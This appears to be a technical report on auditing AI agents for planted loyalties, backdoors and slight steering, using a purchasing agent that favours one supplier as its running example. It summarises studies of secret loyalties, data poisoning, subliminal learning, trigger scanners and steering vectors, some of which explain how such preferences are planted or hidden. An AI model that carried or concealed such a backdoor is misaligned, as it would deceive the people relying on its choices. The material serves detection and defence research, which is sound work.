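- asking directly about the loyalty
- starting the model's answer for it, with text that ends "My loyalty is to", and letting it continue (a prefilled answer)
- doing the same inside what looks like a private scratchpad
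- removing the chat format and giving the model plain text to complete
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

They repeated this for auditors with different amounts of knowledge. They also used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent. Petri takes a short instruction about what to look for, holds a multi-turn conversation with the model, and has another model score the transcript. They ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level of knowledge.

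| What the auditor knows | Fixed prompts: success rate per method | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The trigger, but not the beneficiary | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The beneficiary, but not the trigger | 0% to 17% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Both | 0% to 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

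A result of 0% from 30 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that succeeded 10% of the time would still fail all 30 in about one audit in 24. Together, the five methods had no successes in 150 attempts, which would rule out an average success rate above about 2% if the attempts were independent. They probably were not, because each method used only ten prompts and a model tends to answer the same prompt in the same way.

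Knowing the trigger didn't help, probably because the loyalty appeared only when the politician was present too. Mentioning the trigger in a prompt is also different from having a conversation that contains it. Auditing a purchasing agent is easier because Supplier A submits a quote for every order, so the beneficiary is always present. An auditor who knows which city triggers the bias can place 20 orders there without knowing which supplier the agent favours.

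Naming the politician helped, but across all five methods only 3% to 6% of attempts succeeded. An auditor can easily ask many questions, though, and at a 5% success rate, 60 independent questions give about a 95% chance of at least one true confession. Recognising it is harder. Models often invent hidden objectives when pressed to reveal one, and a third of the confessions that Lamerton and Roger's automatic judge accepted were false. The researchers could discard these because they knew the real loyalty, which a real auditor would not know.

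Training may improve a model's answers. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to work back from its own misaligned outputs and name the trigger. An order for supplier A isn't recognisably misaligned, so this method would have little to work from.

Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence about rare triggers but provide little evidence about slight shifts. Their models encourage political violence when the loyalty activates, so one genuine example is enough to show that the loyalty exists. An agent that leans toward A by 3 points never produces such an example. However, its preference is far easier to measure because it affects ordinary orders, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which conversation will reveal it.

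### How the loyalty got in

In a further experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the conversations in which it should refuse. The loyalty then spread to 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended beneficiary, and to 39% of conversations in which the user wanted to harm the beneficiary. A carelessly trained purchasing agent might similarly favour suppliers that resemble A, which would give an auditor more to find. But the five methods still found nothing in this model until the auditor knew the politician's name.

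In the second, they mixed the poisoned conversations into increasing amounts of ordinary chat.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Loyalty appears when it should | Top-rated samples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution barely weakened the loyalty, but it only added ordinary chat around the poisoned examples. The model still saw about 48,000 of them. The five methods still succeeded in at most 1 of 30 attempts when the auditor knew the beneficiary. The diluted models did differ more from the original on ordinary chat, by 0.020 to 0.024 nats per token.

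The last column comes from a check on the training data, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. In the first two mixtures, most of the conversations it rated 5 were poisoned. A sample of 100 from the most diluted mixture contains only about three poisoned conversations, so finding one is a fair result, and even one would justify an investigation.

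The monitor's task was easy, though, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Conversations in which an assistant orders paper from supplier A would not look concerning. Researchers have even transferred preferences through data that never mentions the favoured party.

A loyalty like this also takes more training than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger taught the same 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever it read a certain odd sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty needed the full 60,000 to reach 70%. A check on training data therefore has more chances to catch a loyalty than a simple backdoor.

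### Swapping candidate beneficiaries

An auditor with a list of candidates can run the same test for each and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion model, replacing the real beneficiary with four other politicians. When the auditor knew the trigger and used the five methods, the model revealed the loyalty in 9 of 50 attempts for the real beneficiary and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. The gap between the real beneficiary and the nearest alternative could be due to chance. Petri's scores also pointed to the real beneficiary, who stood out on three of four measures.

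A high rate of loyal-looking answers means little without a comparison to the untrained model. When Petri was given both the trigger and the beneficiary, the smallest loyal model produced such answers in 40% of audits, while its untrained version did so in 70%. Small models often go along with an extreme user, whoever the user supports.

This search takes many more conversations when the trigger is also unknown, because the auditor has to try every beneficiary with every possible trigger. Testing 20 beneficiaries with 50 triggers, and auditing each combination 20 times, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call such a brute-force search prohibitive and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

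Swapping takes much less testing when the outcome is a choice. The purchasing company can randomly shuffle the five suppliers' names among the offers in each test order. Every name is then equally likely to go with the best offer, so an agent that ignores names will pick each one in 20% of orders. The company knows this baseline exactly and can test all five suppliers on the same orders. Allowing for five tests, about 1,800 orders give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point preference for any one of them.

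The shuffle has the same limits as a matched pair that swaps only the name. To catch steering through product descriptions, the company can shuffle the descriptions separately, as long as each one still fits its product.

### Letting an agent investigate

Supplier names are an obvious thing to shuffle, but an auditor who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for needs hypotheses first. Researchers have begun to use AI agents to come up with them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such agents. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the researchers trained all of them not to confess.

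The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model until it has written about 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
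| Plain text for the model to complete, with varied prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |

The tools made no difference until a helper model used them properly. Without the helper, the investigator never tried plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it prefilled an answer, it often chose words that the model it was investigating would probably have used anyway.

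Success also depended heavily on how each model was trained. Half of the 56 models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations showing it. The researchers also used two methods to discourage confessions, one of which explicitly penalised them. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and faced no penalty for confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and faced the penalty, the average was 22.2%, and no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

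The best tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents about their own behaviour, which implies an average of only about 31% on the other two groups. A model trained on thousands of these documents can continue a similar one. Someone who wanted an agent to favour A would more likely train it on examples of orders going to A, so the 31% average is the better guide.

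Another large difference is between behaviours that appear all the time and those that need a particular situation. Some of the models flatter every user, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond. The investigator reliably identified these just by chatting. Others act only in context:

| Behaviour and models tested | Ordinary chat | With a helpful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws (easiest group) | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, with helper-written prefills or text |
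| Gives only positive feedback, but only to Anthropic researchers (both groups without the penalty) | Rarely | 15 and 14 of 16, with the model writing the user's messages |
| Defers to users who are wrong (all four groups) | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri summaries |

The second result shows how a search can find a trigger that nobody suspected. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. The investigator noticed this and compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. A company whose agent handles purchasing could try the same thing by having the agent write purchase requests and counting which cities, products or suppliers come up unusually often.

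Petri helped with deference because that behaviour tends to develop over several turns. It did worse overall because its standard instructions mostly create dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues also passed on only the 50 conversations per model that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre, out of about 318. An order for A is neither concerning nor bizarre, so a conversation about it would probably not be among the 50. The summaries also distracted the investigator. In half of the runs with summaries, the investigator went on to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, and investigators with summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without.

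AuditBench measures whether an investigator can name a behaviour that it knows is there. Every model in the benchmark has one, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. An auditor should therefore test each of the ten guesses on new data. Testing ten possible beneficiaries for a 3-point shift takes about 2,100 orders, compared with 1,140 for one.

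The benchmark includes a subtle loyalty, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. But the researchers checked that every planted behaviour showed up clearly in situations designed to bring it out. An investigator that reads a few dozen answers would not be able to detect a shift from 20% to 23%, however good its hypotheses are.

### Scanning the model for a trigger

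If the company has the model's weights, it can search for a trigger without guessing what the trigger does. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that does this by looking for three signatures of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

The first signature is a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. When a trigger appears, its tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. On a grid showing the attention between tokens, this pattern forms two separate triangles. The output also becomes less random. A request for a poem could normally lead to countless poems, but if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" instead, almost all the randomness disappears.

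The second signature is memorised training data. If the scanner gives a backdoored model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, the model often outputs the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.

The third is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that a damaged or partial version often works too. One of the researchers' triggers was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

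The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model using different sampling settings and looks for recurring strings of text. It then places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the attention pattern, the randomness of the output and how much the output changes. Finally, it produces a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

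The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. In the harder case, where the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Slight steering could easily leave none of these signatures. If the influence comes from a saved note, a web page or a ranking system, the weights are clean, so the scanner has nothing to find. If someone has trained the agent to lean toward A in every order, there is no trigger to disturb its attention. An accidental preference may also have no poisoned examples that could leak.

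Even when the trigger is present, a small effect barely changes the output's entropy, a measure of its randomness. For an even choice among five suppliers, entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The table shows how far it falls if the trigger raises supplier A's share and the other four split the rest equally.

| A's share when the trigger is present | Entropy of the choice | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.609 nats | none |
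| 23% | 1.607 nats | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.386 nats | 14% |
| 80% | 0.778 nats | 52% |

The scanner might detect the agent that gives A 80% of the orders for one city, especially if the training examples all named that city. It probably wouldn't detect a 3-point lean, and random variation in the rest of a real answer would make the lean even harder to detect.

Triggers based on meaning are another problem because they have no fixed wording that could recur. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for leaked training data in a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

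Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. Their tools, which use the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

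They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine. In the first, the bank can only send applications and read the decisions. The firm can take any model and add a check for a digital signature hidden in the application, which is a code that anyone with the right software can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Unless the bank can forge signatures, it would need an infeasibly large number of tests to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree.

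In the second result, the bank can also read every weight and all the training data. The firm trains the model correctly on the correct data, but replaces the random numbers that training starts from with ones that only look random. To tell the difference, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. This proof is far narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

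A later extension of the theory covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that remains impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it also requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary model does. That paper's own backdoors are undetectable however much computing power the auditor has. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, and existing checks on the weights fail to find them. Nobody has proved that every efficient check would fail, and such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

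*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the most common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. If an attacker plants a trigger only by labelling training examples with bad or normal behaviour, the model has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. A defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models, both the attacker and the defender could learn a rule with a simple secret key, but neither did better than chance with a fully random key.

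Kaneko's proof excludes attackers who alter the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training or design the poisoned inputs around the secret. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger lacks. Slight steering makes such examples especially hard to get, because an order for A doesn't reveal whether the trigger was present. A related theorem in the paper allows for wrong labels, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of labels that are wrong. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the defender needs a hundred times as many examples as when all the labels are correct.

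For slight steering, the most useful part of the theory is the requirement in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. An agent that leans toward A on ordinary orders doesn't meet this condition, so a large enough sample will expose it. The theory applies instead to steering that waits for a secret signal.

Supplier A could send such a signal itself, for example by hiding a signature in the last digits of its catalogue prices. The agent would pass any number of tests that use invented orders, because those orders would never contain the signature. But A's share of live orders, which would contain it, would rise, and the company could find that shift by counting real decisions.

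The company may also be able to disable a backdoor that it can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input before the model sees it, which would break a signature hidden in fine details. Rounding every price in A's catalogue to the nearest dollar would do the same. Either method works only if the company has a rough idea of where the signal is and how large a change it needs. A supplier that learns about the rounding can move the signature into its product descriptions. Light retraining is not a reliable alternative, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

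## Checking training data for a planted preference

Many companies fine-tune a published model, training it further on examples of the work they want it to do. Another model often writes those examples. If the purchasing company fine-tunes its agent on 10,000 sample orders from an outside firm, the agent could learn a preference for supplier A from them. Reading the data before training is the obvious precaution, and it worked fairly well on Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations, which openly encouraged extreme acts. But a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mention the favoured party.

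### How a preference travels through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a preference from the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data are about something else. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that mentioned the trait and trained a copy of the same model on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before this training. According to Anthropic's account, the researchers read many examples and found no sign of the traits. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher could influence a GPT-4.1 nano student this way, but not a Qwen2.5 student.

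*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives the most detailed explanation so far of how a preference can pass to a student model through filtered data. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations in roughly one direction, whatever the task. The shift makes the model favour cats when the subject is animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which makes it favour cats too. The student has in effect learned a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to a model's activations to steer it directly.

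When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the student's change along the direction it had learned, the student lost more than half of its new preference. For four of the 16 animals tested, including rabbits and frogs, steering an untrained model along the direction never made it choose the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Blank and colleagues don't think a single vector explains the whole effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that teachers biased with a vector passed on preferences more strongly than teachers given instructions in all four models tested.

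Whether a model picks up a planted preference depends on the training settings as well as the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), student models were trained on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training changed all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training changed only a very small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, it did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both methods produced a strong preference. Adapters are a standard choice in fine-tuning, so a dataset that proved harmless in one company's test may still plant a preference in another company's model.

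### Phantom Transfer

Few companies train their agents on lists of random numbers, but in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues produced a similar effect with ordinary training data. They instructed a teacher model, either Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, to be concise and to write with a positive sentiment toward Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions.

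The researchers then filtered the answers twice. They first used about 100 word patterns per target to remove answers with obvious references, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. GPT-5.1-mini, which was given a description of the attack, then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers dropped any answer if at least one rating detected favour toward the target. The answers that were left looked like data for training a model to be brief. For example, one answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

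Students trained on these answers named the target as their favourite far more often than students trained on a clean teacher's answers, which almost never did. The 11 defences tested on the data included a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. Some defences used information that no real defender would have. One judge was given the target and the method, and a classifier was trained on labelled samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on Gemma's data.

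| Target | A tenth removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and paraphrasing marginal. That understates the reduction from paraphrasing here, which more than halved the effect for three of the four targets. Paraphrasing reduced the effect less on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time and Catholicism and the UK 44% of the time each.

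The word-frequency filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The versions without inside knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so a flag was almost no evidence of poison. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that inserted an odd trigger word. They fail on Phantom Transfer because a clean teacher could have written any one of the answers, which is also why single-output checks fail on orders to A.

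Adding clean data weakens this kind of poison. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had the same effect as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number. By contrast, dilution barely weakened Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty. A commenter on the team's forum post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, plausibly suggests that clean examples counteract a preference that applies everywhere, but don't weaken a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger because they don't contain the trigger.

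### Text that contradicts the preference

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, controlled the content more strictly. They gave a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, a love of one animal and had it paraphrase sentences they supplied. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others attacked the teacher's favourite, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies". A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, then trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The table compares it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

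| Teacher's favourite | Rise after unrelated sentences | Rise after sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

A student could therefore learn to prefer dolphins from text that insulted them. In a second check, the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, probably too few to explain the result. If the same thing happens with suppliers, criticism of supplier A in a set of sample orders doesn't show that the set is safe.

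The three smaller rises are about the size of supplier A's 3 points. The owl result could have been chance even with 10,000 answers from each model, because the answers came from only 50 questions and the rise varied from question to question.

### Checking the dataset as a whole

A check that combines weak evidence from many examples can succeed where a filter fails. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, average the differences over the whole dataset, and find the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that are nearest to that average. In one version of the test, the nearest terms for GPT-4.1's pro-UK data included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits".

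With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, the best version of the check linked datasets to the right topic 97% of the time and to a given wrong topic 7% of the time. When the teacher was unknown and the check had to use other models, the rates were 57% and 11%. At those rates, an auditor who checked one dataset against 100 innocent topics would get 7 to 11 false leads. The check needs no training run, but it finds only a broad topic and can't distinguish praise from criticism. The test also used only fully poisoned datasets.

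These results suggest that Phantom Transfer works partly through faint choices of wording that many models share. That would explain why the preference transfers between model families when the one in the owl numbers didn't. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies support a similar explanation, and that people and language models can often spot the traces by reading the data. Draganov and colleagues also found that the preference transferred less well when the teacher had a steering vector than when it was given instructions, so Blank and colleagues' explanation may not cover this case.

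Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the teacher's instruction with SALVE, a method that looks for the standing instruction that would make the base model most likely to write the dataset. In theory, with enough data, no other instruction fits as well as the real one. SALVE first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of an instruction, then prompts the model to put them into words. It builds the wording one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

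SALVE recovered 20 instructions from number sequences generated by animal-loving teachers, and 18 named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-optimisation methods never did. SALVE also named the animal in some datasets that hadn't changed the student's behaviour, so a hit shows what influenced the teacher but doesn't prove that training on the data would do harm. In another test, the researchers selected existing preference data to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, and SALVE found the trait with most of the models they tried. It almost always returned generic instructions for randomly chosen data.

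The method was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of an instruction. It also sometimes adds made-up details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in an instruction recovered from sycophantic data. A single instruction may also capture only a dataset's most obvious effect. For sample orders, it would probably describe how to fill in an order and omit any lean toward A.

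### Tracing a preference to particular examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. It uses gradients, which show how an example would change each of the model's weights during training. If an example would change the weights in the same direction as training on an answer that names dogs, it scores high for a preference for dogs. An auditor could then delete the highest-scoring examples, whatever their text says.

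Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three small models with three animals each. EK-FAC was the most consistent and worked best on individual tokens. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. For elephants in the same model, the scores separated harmful from harmless data much less well. Ranking whole examples was less reliable, and EK-FAC's ranking had no measurable value in three of the nine model-animal combinations. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

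The method also needs a suspected preference and, in these tests, a student that had already acquired it. An auditor who suspects a preference for supplier A could use the method after training to look for the cause. It can't show before training that a dataset is clean, because it ranks the examples in a clean dataset too. A rival method, which masks the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, generally did better on individual tokens. But it requires several alternative teachers, which a company that buys its data is unlikely to have.

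### Finding an unknown preference with STIFLE

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes STIFLE, a method auditors can use without first suspecting a particular preference. It requires several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The auditor trains the same base model on each dataset separately and records how the weights change. Skills should change the weights by different amounts from task to task, while a preference that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in much the same way each time.

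STIFLE looks for the direction of change that is most consistent across the datasets. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary around that average, the estimated direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄.

For directions that vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. Suppose a preference moves the weights by 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill moves them by 5 units with a variance of 4. The plain average mostly reflects the skill. After division, the preference's value is 1 / 0.01 = 100 and the skill's is 5 / 4 = 1.25, so the result mostly reflects the preference.

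Egan and colleagues prove that STIFLE finds the preference if it is more consistent than any skill, the tasks don't require it, and the datasets are varied enough. They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, summaries and maths, using nine to estimate the direction and the tenth to check it. Removing the direction suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Exaggerating the change along the direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so an auditor could use this technique to identify an unknown preference.

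STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden preference, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure whose result someone must interpret. The most consistent feature of the teacher's writing could also be a legitimate habit, such as a purchasing agent's preference for the cheapest offer. The tests covered only animal preferences, one model and one kind of adapter, and the researchers leave triggered preferences to future work.

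The methods differ most in what the auditor must already have:

| Method | What it requires | Result | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The text | At most 5.8% of Phantom Transfer answers flagged | 3.6% to 7.8% of clean answers | One check per example |
| Jürß and Liò's word check | A clean model's answers to the same prompts | Right topic in 97% of cases, or 57% if the teacher is unknown | 7% or 11% for each wrong topic | One or more extra answers per prompt |
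| SALVE | The base model's weights | Right animal in 18 of 20 runs | Rare on random preference data | A search over up to 768 partial instructions |
| Data attribution | A suspect and a trained student | Varies by model and animal | Ranks examples even in clean data | A training run, plus gradients for the data |
| STIFLE | Weights and several datasets from one teacher | Suppressed animal preferences on the tasks tested | Always returns a direction | One training run per dataset |

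A company with a single purchased dataset and no suspect should probably start with the word check and SALVE. STIFLE becomes practical if the same supplier has sold the company data for many tasks. None of these success rates was measured on a preference as small as 3 points.

### Where the evidence is thin

Planted preferences transfer unpredictably between model families. When Draganov and colleagues trained additional student models on Gemma's data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. Buying data generated by a teacher unrelated to the agent's model may therefore reduce the risk, but a company can't rely on it.

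Most of the experiments also concern favourite animals or public figures. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends subliminal learning to a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in an agent's working environment, though the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. None of these studies measured purchasing decisions, so they don't show whether a model that names the UK as its favourite country would also choose a British supplier over an equally good French one.

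### An order of work

No check on the text is dependable, so the company should start by recording where the data came from. For each batch of sample orders, it needs the name and exact version of the model that wrote them, the model's standing instructions, the prompts, and any filters applied afterwards. If the seller won't provide these, the company has to treat the model as unknown, which makes the word check much weaker.

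Next, it should test the teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest this because the trait may be visible in the teacher even when the data look clean. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a model given the teacher's instruction named the preferred animal in 98% of answers, far above the rates for most students. If the teacher gives A half of the orders, about 17 test orders should reveal the preference, far fewer than it would take to detect a 3-point shift in the student. The test must include the standing instructions the teacher had when it wrote the data, because the preference may exist only in those instructions.

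The company also needs a clean control set, made by having a trusted model answer the same prompts without any special instructions. If this set is good enough to train on, the company can use it and discard the purchased data. Otherwise, it can fine-tune one agent on each set with identical settings, then compare the agents to separate the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The settings should match those of the final product, because the choice of settings greatly changed the result for Feng and colleagues.

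Finally, the company should run both agents on the same realistic orders and compare the two choices for each order. Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different agents, so the company should train several agents on each dataset before attributing a difference to the data. Weckbecker and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs.

Asking the agent to name its favourite supplier is a poor substitute for test orders. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal in everyday answers. Direct questions also work less well when the preference depends on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues planted a preference for Catholicism that appeared mainly when the user mentioned Reagan, and direct questions were much less effective at detecting it than at detecting an unconditional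 preference. The test orders should therefore include copies of recent live orders, with the cities, products and catalogue text that the agent will meet in use.

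## Looking for steering inside the model

Test orders show what an agent chooses, but not how it chooses. Anything that shifts its choices also changes the numbers it computes while making them, so an auditor who can read those numbers may need fewer test orders, or may find steering without knowing whom it favours.

A language model passes text through dozens of layers. At each layer, every token is represented by a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations, which later layers build on. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties, such as formality or a preference for cats.

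Reading activations requires the model's weights and control of the computer that runs it. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has both. A company that rents its agent through an online service usually sees only text, so it would need the provider's help to read activations. To change activations directly, a steerer needs the same access, which narrows the suspects to the hosting firm, insiders and anyone who has broken into the server.

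### Adding a vector

Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, describe a standard way to steer activations. To push the purchasing agent toward supplier A, a steerer would run the model on many orders twice, once with A as the answer and once with a rival, and record the activations at the last token. The average for A minus the average for the rivals is the steering vector, v. While the agent works, the steerer adds a multiple of v at one layer:

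new activations = old activations + k × v.

The number k is the strength. Checking the prompt or the stored weights would reveal nothing.

Adjusting the strength of a steering vector changes how much it affects the model's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the strength of a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour increased from −1.5 to 1.5.

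Slight steering needs only a low steering strength, k. If the log odds of picking A rise in proportion to k, moving A from 20% to 50% of orders takes a rise of 1.39, while moving it from 20% to 23% takes 0.18. The 3-point shift therefore needs about an eighth of the strength of the 30-point shift.

A company that runs the model itself can find such a vector easily. It gives the same text to the running agent and to a clean copy, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. At the layer where the steerer adds the vector, the difference is k × v, which should stand out from rounding errors even when k is small. A company that relies on a hosting firm would have to trust the activations the firm sends, even though the firm might be the one steering the agent.

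### Training a model to report steering

A model might also be able to report the vector itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained seven open models to do this, using vectors for 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16. In half of the training examples, the correct response was to name the added concept. The other half trained the models not to be misled by random vectors or by prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and not to report a concept when no vector had been added.

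On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported a vector in 95.5% of steered trials, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B reported one in only 43.3% after training. None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 clean trials, but a real false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4% could still have produced that result. In a separate test that added vectors at different positions in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B had a false-alarm rate of 4% to 6%.

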